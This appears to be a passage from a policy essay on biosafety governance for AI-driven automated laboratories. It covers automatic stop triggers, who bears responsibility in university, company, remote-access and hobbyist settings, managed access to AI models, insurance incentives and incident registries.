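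The stop condition has to be fast enough for the machine. Participants in a 2025 workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* strongly supported "if-then" rules, which tie a specific trigger to a response agreed in advance. If the trigger depended on a monthly committee meeting, a laboratory running 80 experiments a day would run more than 1,500 between meetings.

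The laboratory needs one trigger that works immediately and another that catches gradual decline. If the software tries to send live material to an instrument that isn't on the approved list, the machine should automatically close any open tubes and then stop, since stopping mid-movement could cause a spill.

Staff can detect gradual decline by counting how often they open the enclosure to clear a fault. Suppose they normally do this twice a week over a 50-week working year. If the faults are independent, eight or more openings in one week would happen by chance only about once in 18 years. At that point, the biosafety officer should halt live work and ask for an inspection. A trigger of seven would catch problems sooner, but it would cause a needless stop about every four or five years. Either the officer or the technician may stop the machine, but the scientist whose project is waiting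 should not decide whether to restart the machine.

### Who is responsible in four settings

The laboratory in the case so far has had a committee, a biosafety officer and a funder. Many laboratories have none of these. The table shows who would have to prevent an accident, and answer for it, if the same machine were in each of four settings in the United States.

| Setting | Who has the duty now | What nobody clearly covers |
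|---|---|---|
| Funded university laboratory | The lead scientist, the university and its biosafety committee, under conditions set by the funder | Software changes that alter the work after approval |
| Private company with no federal money | The company, mainly as an employer | Independent review before the work starts |
| Remote-access automated laboratory | The operator for its building and staff, and the customer for the purpose of the work | The experiment as a whole |
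| Hobbyist at home | The hobbyist | Almost everything, including training, review and waste |

The university is the easiest setting because every task in the case has somebody to do it, and a funder can make the tests a condition of the grant. The main weakness is expertise. A committee of biologists may not realise that a software update can move an experiment to another instrument. The committee could add an automation engineer and require notice of major updates. The federal policy of July 2026 won't help much, since it leaves out purely computational work and concentrates on changes to the organism.

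A private company can use the same methods, but it doesn't have to show anyone the results. A careful company may well be safer than a poor university, but outsiders can't tell a careful company from a careless one. This problem is growing. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues now count industry among the main builders of autonomous laboratories, and they report that one company, Lila Sciences, has raised roughly half a billion dollars to build robotic "AI science factories".

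In a remote-access laboratory, a customer sends instructions to robots in another location, perhaps with the help of a third company's AI model. NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* explains that this makes responsibility unclear because no party sees everything. The AI developer knows what its model can do, the researcher knows the project's purpose, and the laboratory controls the experiment. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues also warn that existing policy doesn't address the misuse concerns raised by connecting capable models to remotely operated laboratories.

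The operator is the best choice for the main duty because it has the building, the machines and the staff who would become infected, and it can refuse to start an experiment. A regulator could require it to review each new type of work, record who authorised it and maintain the stop conditions. The customer would have to declare truthfully what the material is. The operator might struggle to check this, so it should handle anything it can't identify at higher containment. Responsibility is least clear in this setting today, but the problem may be the easiest to fix because there are far fewer operators than customers.

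No such fix exists for hobbyists. They have no employer, funder or committee, so they decide for themselves whether the experiments they design are safe. A community laboratory that provides bench space could take on the duty by requiring training and reviewing projects. People who work at home with ordinary supplies have no such organisation, although most home projects involve fairly harmless material and far fewer than 20,000 experiments a year.

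### Managed access, insurance and reporting

GovAI's certificate for users of powerful AI models would create a duty-holder in some of these gaps, because a named person or institution would have to vouch for the laboratory. It would suit private companies, which often want the best models and can afford an inspection. It would be much less effective with hobbyists, because anyone can download open-source tools without permission. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an analysis of 57 leading biological AI tools in which 61.5% of those rated potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

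Requiring a certificate could also make some laboratories less safe. A small laboratory with no biosafety officer may have no better source of safety advice than an AI model, and the rule would take that away. Developers should therefore keep basic safety help, such as how to respond to a spill, open to everyone and require certificates only for the abilities that make hazardous work possible. For automated laboratories, controlling access to the robots makes more sense than controlling access to the model. A customer refused by one AI company can use another model, but still needs a laboratory to carry out the work.

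Insurers can also encourage safer practices through their prices and conditions, as NTI points out. In the imaginary laboratory, 0.1 incidents a year at $200,000 each come to an expected loss of $20,000 a year. An insurer could cover these incidents and charge a lower premium if the laboratory runs the decontamination cycle.

The insurer would have little reason to care about outbreaks. With material that spreads, the assumed one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 billion outbreak adds $100,000 a year to the expected harm. If the policy pays no more than $10 million per incident, the insurer would bear only $100 of that, so the price would reflect a thousandth of the outbreak risk. An outbreak could also cross borders and take months to trace, and NTI asks which country's courts would decide the case and whose insurance would pay. Compulsory insurance could make companies and remote operators take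 ordinary accidents more seriously, but the government would still have to deal with the worst ones directly. Few hobbyists would buy insurance unless a community laboratory or a supplier insisted.

Somebody must already have a duty to report, because a registry doesn't create one. A funder can impose that duty on universities, but imposing it on companies and remote operators would probably take a law or an insurer's condition. People also need protection from punishment for honest reports, or they will fill the registry with trivial events and leave out the embarrassing ones.

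Automated laboratories could nevertheless make a registry far more useful than past records of laboratory infections. Those records didn't include how many hours or experiments the accidents came from. An automated laboratory counts its work as it goes, which made it possible to report AutoDNA's hardware steps exactly. Suppose 50 laboratories like the one in this case joined a registry and together ran a million experiments a year. If the true rate were one incident in 200,000 experiments, they would record about five a year. After three years and about 15 incidents, regulators would know the rate to within roughly a factor of two. Fifty laboratories working at the old pace, with the old incident rate, would have needed 30 years to record that many incidents.

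That rate would describe laboratories that take part, detect their incidents and report them honestly. It would be a poor guide to accidents at companies that stay out or among hobbyists who never hear of the registry, where accidents may be most common.
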